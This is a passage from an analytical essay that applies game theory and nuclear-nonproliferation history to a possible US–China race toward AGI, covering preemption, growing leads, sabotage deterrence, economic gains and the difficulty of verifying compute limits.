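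The other assumption is that the cautious option is slower development, not a halt. Under mutual restraint somebody still gets AGI, but without incurring c, so the two countries lose nothing on average by holding back. It would be much harder to make a ban attractive. Suppose a world without AGI is worth 0 to both countries, and a country that broke the ban alone would be certain to get A. A country would then prefer mutual restraint only if c were above 10, compared with 1.2 when both slow down. The model therefore fits agreements to slow development better than agreements never to build AGI.

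### Moving early for fear of coming second

Investment theory suggests that uncertainty should make states patient. When a project is irreversible and might go badly wrong, waiting lets them learn more before committing. Even rivals in a winner-takes-all race may both wait if the uncertainty is large enough. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

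Tan's answer is preemption. AGI is worth V if it turns out to be safe, which happens with probability π, and π rises with the time spent on safety research. Deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, both countries lose D, whichever of them deployed it. The follower gets a share s of the value and the leader gets the rest. (Tan writes this share as S, which here already stands for the payoff from restraining alone.) The payoffs are:

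Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading beats following whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2s)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − s)π), a threshold that rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

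With the illustrative values V = 100, π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 500 and s = 0, the thresholds are 12.5 and 137.5, so these countries are well inside the region. The leader expects −30 and the follower −100. Each country expects to lose by deploying AGI, but deploys it anyway because it expects to lose more if the other deploys first.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs to leader and follower. This seems too pessimistic, because comparing leader with follower omits the case in which neither country deploys, as Nicholson did with the Seistan railway. If that outcome is worth 0, each country prefers it to leading at −30. If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, each has an expected payoff of −65. The ordering is R (0) > T (−30) > P (−65) > S (−100), which is an assurance game in which each country needs to be about 54 per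 cent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

This reduces Tan's continuous race to a single choice, so the figure is only rough. But it suggests that countries in the suicide region are in the worse equilibrium of an assurance game, and that reassurance could move them to the better one. Restraint is harder above the upper threshold, where AGI looks safe or valuable enough that leading (T) is worth more than a world in which nobody deploys (R), so reassurance would not help.

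Tan accepts part of this when discussing verification. If a country could confirm that its rival was years away from deploying AGI, it could ignore the threat of preemption and wait until its own system was safe. But near the end of the race, a country that confirmed its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system before it lost its chance.

A government that believes its own system is safer than its rival's also makes the race worse. If it puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, letting the rival go first adds a tenth of D to the expected loss, or 50 in the example. The worse such a government thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to be first.

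Sharing the gains has the opposite effect. At s = 0.25 the lower threshold doubles to 25, and at s = 0.45 it reaches 125, which is above V, so neither country would want to preempt the other. Tan suggests "windfall clauses", under which the winner promises part of its gains to others, as one way to raise s. It would be hard for a country to trust the winner to keep this promise after becoming much more powerful.

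The urgency in this model therefore comes from setting s close to zero. Tan justifies this value by assuming, without deriving it, that the first country with AGI would dominate the second in every domain.

### Whether a lead grows

The best argument that the second country would get almost nothing is that AI leads compound. A developer whose systems help with AI research can build the next systems sooner, and those systems help even more. A small head start could then become a large lead in capability.

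METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that this has begun. METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading American developer, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

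METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, may be less than a year away. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

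The twofold estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. New methods may also account for some of the recent speed-up in AI generally. Epoch AI, a research institute, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

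Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This makes the findings harder to check, but it is also evidence that at least one leading firm believes its rivals could move faster if they knew what it knows. A lead that rests partly on secrets is valuable, but espionage or a departing employee could shorten it.

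Compounding alone doesn't make a lead permanent. Suppose that one country is six months ahead of another, and that research doubles in speed once a country's systems reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and moves twice as fast as its rival for the next six months. By the time the rival reaches it, the gap has grown from six months of progress at the old pace to twelve. Both then move at the doubled pace, so the rival still reaches every later level six months after the leader.

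The same is true if the speed-up keeps growing, as long as the rival has the resources to follow the same path. The gap in capability may become enormous while the gap in time stays at six months. More chips would let the leader widen the time gap, and imitation would let the follower catch up. If neither happens, being first is decisive only if the leader can use those six months to do something the follower can't undo later.

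The current gap between the United States and China appears small. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By then the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, though China Daily is a state newspaper and may not have used the same measure.

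A percentage gap in performance is hard to convert into a lead in months, let alone into power. When the best models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap narrows even if one is still far more capable on harder problems. Developers also keep stronger models for internal use. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only if one includes its unreleased models, so comparisons of public models could miss the kind of lead that compounding would produce.

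In the RAND model, a narrow gap has two opposing effects on the incentive to race. It lowers A − B if the loser can catch up quickly, which weakens the incentive. It also lowers x, because a country that slows down while its rival is close behind is likely to lose first place, and this strengthens the incentive. If A − B falls from 6 to 2 while x falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of racing falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and with c = 1 the game becomes an assurance game. But if A − B only falls to 4, the value of racing rises to 1.6 and the dilemma gets worse. The effect of a narrow gap therefore depends largely on how quickly the loser could catch up after AGI, which present rankings don't measure.

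The political effects are unclear too. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's advances have increased the pressure on its American rivals and left the United States facing a major decision about its AI policy. At the same time, the American and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about the dangers of AI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

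Near-equality could also give the two leaders a reason to work together. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would enforce standards for separating military from civilian AI. A state that expected to gain a large lead over its rival would have little reason to join, because it could later set the standards alone.

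### What the leader could do with its lead

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, thinks AGI would give its owner much less power over a nuclear-armed state than people fear. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea. A country that used AGI to become vastly richer or build much better conventional weapons still could not safely invade a nuclear rival unless it could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a first strike or had a nearly perfect defence.

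Fearon doubts that AGI could provide either. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Even a superintelligent system would therefore struggle to estimate the odds of success, and a leader who relied on its estimate would risk losing cities if it was wrong. The defender could make the problem harder by adding decoys.

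A perfect missile shield faces similar problems and would also encourage rivals to deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them in or sending them underwater. Russia's work on a long-range nuclear torpedo seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. States could protect the systems that control their nuclear weapons from cyberattacks by isolating them more thoroughly from outside networks and relying on printed codes.

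AGI that could control the minds of generals or whole populations would get around all of these defences, but Fearon considers this fanciful. A more realistic worry is that the leader could win limited wars over territory its rival does not consider vital. For example, China might use AGI to improve its targeting and disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon also expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which would endanger both powers.

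If this is right, being second is less dangerous for the United States and China than Tan assumes, because each would keep the ability to deter conquest and extreme coercion. If this raises the second country's payoff, B, from 4 to 7 in the RAND example, racing is worth 0.6, half as much as before. Even the case with c = 1 becomes an assurance game, with a required confidence of 60 per cent.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion but less informative about markets, technical standards and influence over third countries, which are also part of A − B. It also helps only if governments believe it. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do. A government that wrongly expects its rival to acquire a disarming first strike will behave as if B were very low.

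Earlier technologies give another reason to doubt that the first state to invent a technology gets all the benefits. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rose mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, and that inventing them first mattered less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits this largely to how widely American firms adopted machine tools and to how many engineers the country trained to use them.

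By this reasoning, a country could reach AGI second and still gain more from it if its firms and public services adopted it faster. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs in their model combine development with adoption. They cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building frontier models and China on using them. If so, the two countries are partly pursuing different goals, and each has less to lose from the other's success than the payoffs imply.

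Advocates of racing can reply that those technologies took decades to spread, which gave latecomers time to adopt them, and that AI that speeds up its own development might not leave that time. But a state that invents something quickly may still be slow to use it. In Fearon's example, a state with a brilliant AI-generated design for drone swarms still has to build factories, set up production and get its army to change how it fights, and each step involves thousands of decisions that people disagree about. These delays give a follower time even if the leader's research is moving extremely fast.

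### Taking the advantage away by sabotage

If the gain from being first is the obstacle to restraint, one response is to stop anyone from getting it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think this could deter such bids because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

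Mutual assured destruction deters nuclear attack partly because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive. Tan points out that a state that refrains from deploying AGI has no such protection, since its rival's AGI could still cause a catastrophe that harms both. Sabotage would restore some of the logic of deterrence because only the state that races would bear the loss.

In the RAND example with c = 1, racing against a restrained rival yields 7.2 and mutual restraint yields 7. If a country that accelerates expects to lose 0.5 to sabotage, whether or not its rival also accelerates, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival falls to 6.7. Mutual restraint then becomes each side's first choice, but each must be at least 70 per cent confident that the other will hold back. If the expected loss were above 1.2, each country would hold back whatever the other did. Penalties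 from outsiders had the same effect on would-be nuclear states, but here the rival has to impose the penalty itself.

The weak point of the sabotage proposal is that the target may doubt the threat, because a state that attacks another great power's data centres risks a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the sabotage proposal.

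The more a state stands to lose by coming second, the more believable it is that the state would risk a war to stop its rival. But a larger prize for coming first also gives the rival more reason to accept the risk of sabotage. If Fearon is right that the prize is limited, neither racing nor sabotage is worth the danger.

Deterrence also fails if holding back doesn't protect a state from attack. Suppose each country in the example expects to lose 0.5 to sabotage even when it keeps to the baseline pace. R then falls to 6.5 while T stays at 6.7, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. A state might well sabotage a restrained rival if it could do so secretly, because slowing the rival down improves its own chance of being first. Mueller notes that many attacks on AI projects, such as cyberattacks and assassinations, could remain covert, which makes it hard to punish the attacker.

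*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches this darker outcome in another RAND model of the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the one-shot game each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Under MAIM, by contrast, states threaten sabotage but hope never to carry it out.

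Root then adds, in turn, the possibility that AGI will yield sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete. This is surprising for repeated play, which is usually expected to help players escape a prisoner's dilemma. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, and the cooperation is on non-proliferation. This resembles the nuclear bargain between the superpowers more than it resembles two leaders giving up a capability themselves.

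The threat of sabotage also complicates the case for slowing down. In the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states must guess at each other's capabilities. A faster and more transparent race might then be safer, because it would shorten the period in which a false alarm could provoke an attack. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's case also depends on transparency, and rivals who fear sabotage have good reason to hide their projects.

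Resilience is a less aggressive way to make coming second tolerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States protect its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. Resilience mainly reduces v, the loss from being left behind, as alliances did for non-nuclear states. But it does not reduce m, the gain from being the only builder, so a state that hoped to gain enough from being first would still race even if its rival had stopped.

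## The economic and scientific gains that restraint would give up

A state can profit from frontier AI without being first, and this may be the most important difference from the nuclear cases. Nuclear weapons earn no income, and a government that forgoes them saves money and can keep its reactors under Article IV of the NPT. Forgoing frontier AI may mean giving up income, medicine and research, because the systems that worry a rival also write software, analyse data and help scientists.

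In the notation of the first section, b changes from −2 in the example of the costly bomb to a positive number. If b is larger than the shared danger (d), the game is Deadlock, and neither inspections nor trust would give either government a reason to stop.

Solingen argues that exporters and borrowers favoured nuclear restraint within their countries. Their counterparts in AI have reason to oppose restraint, because they sell the technology, invest in it or use it at work, and restraint threatens their income.

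How much this matters depends on the size of b. Governments act on the gains they expect, which so far are much larger than any that economists have measured.

### Gains measured so far

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that the boom in data-centre construction had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the stock market boom that came with it brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that.

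These figures measure the demand created when firms buy chips and put up buildings, and they leave out whatever AI does for the people who use it. They may also overstate what the United States would lose by stopping, since the economy was already at full employment and the boom pushed up interest rates for everyone else. If the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would fall, by the same model's estimate, by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, which would be unpleasant but well short of a recession.

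Productivity is a better guide to b. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Neither figure isolates AI's contribution. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

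Feng (冯, 2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), reports Furman's own guess that AI has added about 0.5 percentage points in total to American productivity since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Feng that total factor productivity, the output firms get from a given amount of labour and equipment, did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025.

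The measured gain may be small partly because AI adoption is still at an early stage. Furman thinks perhaps 10 per cent of firms have learned to use AI well and become much more productive. Some others are temporarily less productive because they pay people to experiment with it. If these experiments succeed, and the many firms that have barely started then do the same, today's figures will greatly understate b.

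The scientific gains are more striking but harder to value in dollars. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two months later Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

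Published discoveries affect the incentives differently from income. Any country can use a published proof, whether or not it built the system that found it. A state that holds back while its rival builds still gets the rival's published science, which reduces v, the loss from being the only state without frontier AI. But if both hold back, nobody makes the discovery. Open science therefore gives a state less reason to match a rival that is building, but it increases what both states give up under mutual restraint. Commercial products and military uses are easier to keep from others, so they give a state more reason to build its own system.

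### Gains that forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, forecasters with excellent records and members of the public how AI would change the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Official and private forecasts are typically closer to 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

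The survey also covered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the results. Their median forecast for growth under this scenario was 3.5 per cent, which would make the economy of 2050 about a quarter larger than under their main forecast ($54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion). They were very unsure, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050.

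These forecasts allow a rough estimate of the output lost by slowing down. If AI accounts for the whole half-point by which the 2.5 per cent forecast exceeds the medium-run baseline, delaying its contribution by one year would leave output about 0.5 per cent lower in each later year. In the rapid scenario, the loss would be about 1.5 per cent. The loss from a permanent halt would be far larger because it would grow every year.

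The survey closed in February 2026, before the year's big mathematical results, and some respondents would probably answer differently now. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The mathematical results might not change the mind of an economist who expects factories, regulators and ageing populations to limit growth.

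The wider literature is even more divided. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. OECD researchers expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a suggestion by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that economic growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would add about 0.7 per cent to output, while growth of 30 per cent a year would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

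Two governments could therefore agree fully about the danger and still be in different games because they accept different growth forecasts. These forecasts also tend to assume no catastrophe. The same paper quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. In his forecast, b is respectable until d occurs.

Investors are betting on large gains from AI. A paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, projects that the American AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. The investors could be wrong about the gains, but a government considering restraint would have to make that case to them.

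### Income earned before AGI arrives

The one-shot RAND model in the previous section leaves these gains out, because it pays the two countries only when one of them develops AGI. Abraham and colleagues add them in a repeated version. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI:

- *C* each if both keep to the cautious baseline pace.
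- *D* each if both accelerate.
- *F* for a country that accelerates alone, and *E* for its cautious rival.

With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives. The countries then receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the race ends.

Suppose that each country picks a pace at the start and keeps to it. On average there are p/(1 − p) rounds before the one in which AGI arrives, which is 9 rounds if p = 0.9. A country's total payoff is its one-shot payoff plus its interim return for each of those rounds. Mutual caution is stable if accelerating alone would not pay, which requires

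C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

The earlier example, with A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.3 and c = 2, was an assurance game. Mutual caution was worth 7 to each country and accelerating alone was worth 6.2, so restraint had a margin of 0.8, or about 0.09 for each of the nine rounds. A country will break the agreement if accelerating alone earns it an extra return of even slightly more than 0.09 per round, although the AGI payoffs by themselves favour caution. That return can be less than one hundredth of the prize for reaching AGI first, which is 10.

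Punishment helps a great deal. Suppose that both countries start out cautious but that if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on (a "grim trigger" strategy). A country that cheats now earns F for one round at most before its rival joins in. Rearranging the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive, caution holds if

(p/(1 − p))(C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the loss from starting a permanent race, and the right side is the gain from a one-round head start. If joint acceleration is worth as much as joint caution (D = C), accelerating alone must bring an extra 2.09 per round to break the agreement, over twenty times as much as before. Each country also has to notice when the other speeds up.

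But the threat of a race deters only countries that would dislike the race. Suppose that accelerating yields the same payoff whether or not the rival does it too (F = D). The agreement then fails if joint acceleration yields just 0.21 more per round than joint caution. Above 0.22, which is the shared loss of 2 divided by nine rounds, the game becomes Deadlock, where both countries prefer racing together to holding back together, so the race no longer works as a punishment.

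The table shows how these limits change with p. Each of the last three columns shows how large the extra return from accelerating can be before mutual caution breaks down.

| p | Average rounds before AGI | Fixed pace (F − C) | Punishment, D = C (F − C) | Punishment, F = D (D − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 2.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.02 |

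Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, which is right when the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, because small rewards for caution can then add up to more than the temptation of AGI. For example, with c = 1 and p = 0.9, caution at a fixed pace is stable if it pays just 0.02 more per round than accelerating alone. But when the one-shot game is an assurance game, as in the table, a high p makes cooperation harder, because accelerating brings income every round and the danger comes only once, at the end. As p approaches 1, even punishment works only if joint caution pays at least as well as joint acceleration.

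The size of the extra return depends on what caution means. A country that spends another month testing each model before selling it still sells the model, so it may lose very little. It could even come out ahead if a hasty rival has accidents that turn the public against AI. A country that stops training more capable models gives up much more. This is another reason to expect agreements on safety testing to be easier than agreements to halt.

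Another odd feature of the model is that accelerating affects who gets AGI but not when. If accelerating also brought AGI sooner, there would be fewer rounds in which to collect interim returns, so those returns would matter less. The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously, but steady returns can still outweigh a large one-time loss, particularly for a government that thinks the loss is far off.

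### Limiting only superintelligence

One reply is that most of the income and most of the danger come from different systems, so states could forgo superintelligence and keep using everything below it. The economic claim is fairly plausible, but whether anyone can define and check such a limit is a separate problem.

Furman told Feng that even if models never improved again, people are using only a small part of what the models can already do. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which workers with AI were 1.81 times as productive as workers without it, and each year of progress in models cut the time a task took by another 8 per cent. So current models save about 45 per cent of the time on these tasks, and at that rate models five years more advanced would save about 64 per cent. Roughly 70 per cent of those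 time savings therefore need no better models, although the share is a little under half if gains are measured by output per hour. The paper projects about 20 per cent productivity growth over a decade, though gains in experiments have often been slow to appear in national statistics.

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists also expect growth to be only one percentage point higher than in their main forecast. Some scientific tools don't depend on frontier AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialised system that a limit on general-purpose AI could leave unrestricted.

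The best counterargument is that the largest gains come from AI that does research by itself. In the growth models that Karger and colleagues review, growth becomes explosive when AI automates both production and research, because each new idea helps produce the next. Other economists they cite expect the gains from AI to be temporary unless it automates the production of ideas. A government that accepts this argument will think a limit on superintelligence gives up most of AI's benefits.

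Whether restraint on superintelligence is an assurance game can depend on how much of b the systems below the limit provide. The profitable technology in the first section had b = 3, m = 2, v = 4 and, in one version, d = 4, which made it a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that systems below the limit provide 2 of the 3 units of b but only 0.5 of the 4 units of danger, and that m and v come entirely from superintelligence. In the decision about superintelligence alone, b is then 1 and d is 3.5. Since d exceeds b + m, which is 3, the game is an assurance game, although each side has to be 91 per cent confident that the other will hold back. If the systems below the limit provide only 1 unit of b, then b + m is 4, which exceeds d, and the prisoner's dilemma remains.

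The limit helps most if a government thinks superintelligence is very dangerous and economically unnecessary. But many people who take superintelligence seriously expect it to be both very dangerous and very valuable. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle how valuable it would be, because they show that AI can do remarkable science without being superintelligent but also make it easier to believe that a stronger system would do much more.

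### Paying for restraint by sharing the benefits

Another reply is that the leading country could share technology with its rival in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain. A leader starts some number of discoveries ahead of a laggard. In each round, both choose whether to do research, which costs money and may produce a discovery. Every discovery brings income from ordinary AI, and more if the rival doesn't have it. Any discovery could also be the last step to "transformative AI", which brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. New technology sometimes fails in ways that hurt both sides.

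Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins. The laggard gets a growing income without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one side is experimenting and it shares technology it has already tested.

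Deals that pay a laggard money to stop research often break down, though they may seem simpler than sharing technology. A laggard that stops research falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will want to resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it may never start paying. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race if the leader breaks its promise.

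When ordinary AI is moderately profitable and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the technology bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Lowering the stakes can also make a deal impossible. If losing the race would harm the laggard less, the laggard is willing to stop at any gap, but the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share.

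If ordinary AI is too profitable, the bargain fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard, because the leader gives up too much by sharing and the laggard gains too much from doing its own research. This obstacle, which a large b also creates elsewhere, is the main reason to doubt that the bargain would work between the United States and China.

Their narrow gap is another reason, since a laggard that expects a good chance of winning will want a lot in return for dropping out of the race. It may also need the leader's help less. Carollo and colleagues note that open-source models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and access to those chips might be a more tempting offer. But chips that run ordinary AI can also help a country race.

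Nuclear history shows that sharing technology can backfire. Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers first drafted the NPT only to stop the spread of weapons, and added the promises of civilian technology because non-nuclear states demanded something in return. They also cite studies which found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether the arrangement did more harm than good. The risk is probably greater in AI, because the knowledge behind profitable products often also leads to more powerful systems.

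Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is a long way off or failures would be very harmful, but it becomes more tempting as the end of the race approaches.

Only the laggard stops in all of these bargains, so they are closer to the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states than to mutual restraint between two leaders. To encourage mutual restraint, the two countries could instead share the rewards of AGI, as under the windfall clauses Tan suggests. Sharing has quite a large effect in the RAND model, because each unit the winner gives the loser narrows the difference between A and B by two. With c = 1, transferring one unit turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a required confidence of 80 per cent.

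But sharing the final prize does little to counter the temptation of income earned along the way. In the repeated game with fixed strategies, c = 2 and p = 0.9, restraint can survive only if accelerating earns no more than an extra 0.09 per round. Splitting the prize equally raises that limit only to 0.22. Sharing the interim income too would weaken the temptation to accelerate alone, but it would not make up for income that neither country earns if both hold back. If they value that income more than they fear the danger, both would prefer an agreement to keep building and split the proceeds.

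## No first weapon to forbid, and compliance that is hard to check

Two governments that both wanted mutual restraint would still have to agree on what counts as building the forbidden technology, and each would need a way to check that the other had not started. Both tasks were hard but manageable in the nuclear cases. With frontier AI, it is hard to define what is forbidden, which makes checking harder too, because inspectors need to know what to look for.

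### What nuclear rules attach to

The NPT's central terms refer to objects and events that are hard to mistake. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Foreign seismographs pick up a first test. India could call its 1974 explosion peaceful, but it could not credibly deny that the explosion had happened.

Inspectors also need something to measure before an explosion. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A skilled designer could probably build one with less, but everyone uses the same figures and can weigh the material.

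The treaty forbids weapons but allows members to produce plutonium and enriched uranium as long as they let the IAEA verify that the purpose is peaceful (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that production is the easier stage to watch because the plants are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a bomb is a small, quick job that a state could do at any of its military bases and pass off as work on conventional explosives. Inspectors therefore concentrate on production, which every route to a bomb requires.

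A state can still stop just short of building a bomb. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) describes how governments bargain with "nuclear latency", the unused ability to make one. In 1975 American intelligence reported that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had all played up the risk that they might go nuclear in order to get military aid and defence commitments from Washington. Japan had done the same to recover Okinawa. Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia later made similar threats.

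Volpe argues that a state's bargaining position is strongest when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Few believe its threat to build a bomb before then, but long afterwards the programme has become hard to stop, so few believe a promise not to build one.

Latency also weakens assurance. Inspections help partly by giving a state time to respond, but they give much less time if a rival could finish a bomb in a few weeks. The rival's neighbours do at least know that a finished bomb is what they are watching for.

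### Where a line for AI could go

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to a significant quantity. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and the chips and electricity needed for a very large training run are hard to hide.

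Both laws impose duties on developers who cross the line but do not forbid crossing it. A compute limit between rival states would go out of date quickly. Physics largely fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better methods keep reducing how much compute a given ability needs. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter as many in two years, and a developer could reach the forbidden ability while staying well under the limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to renegotiate it each time, and it would cover a growing number of ordinary models. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason, neither of which counts as training.

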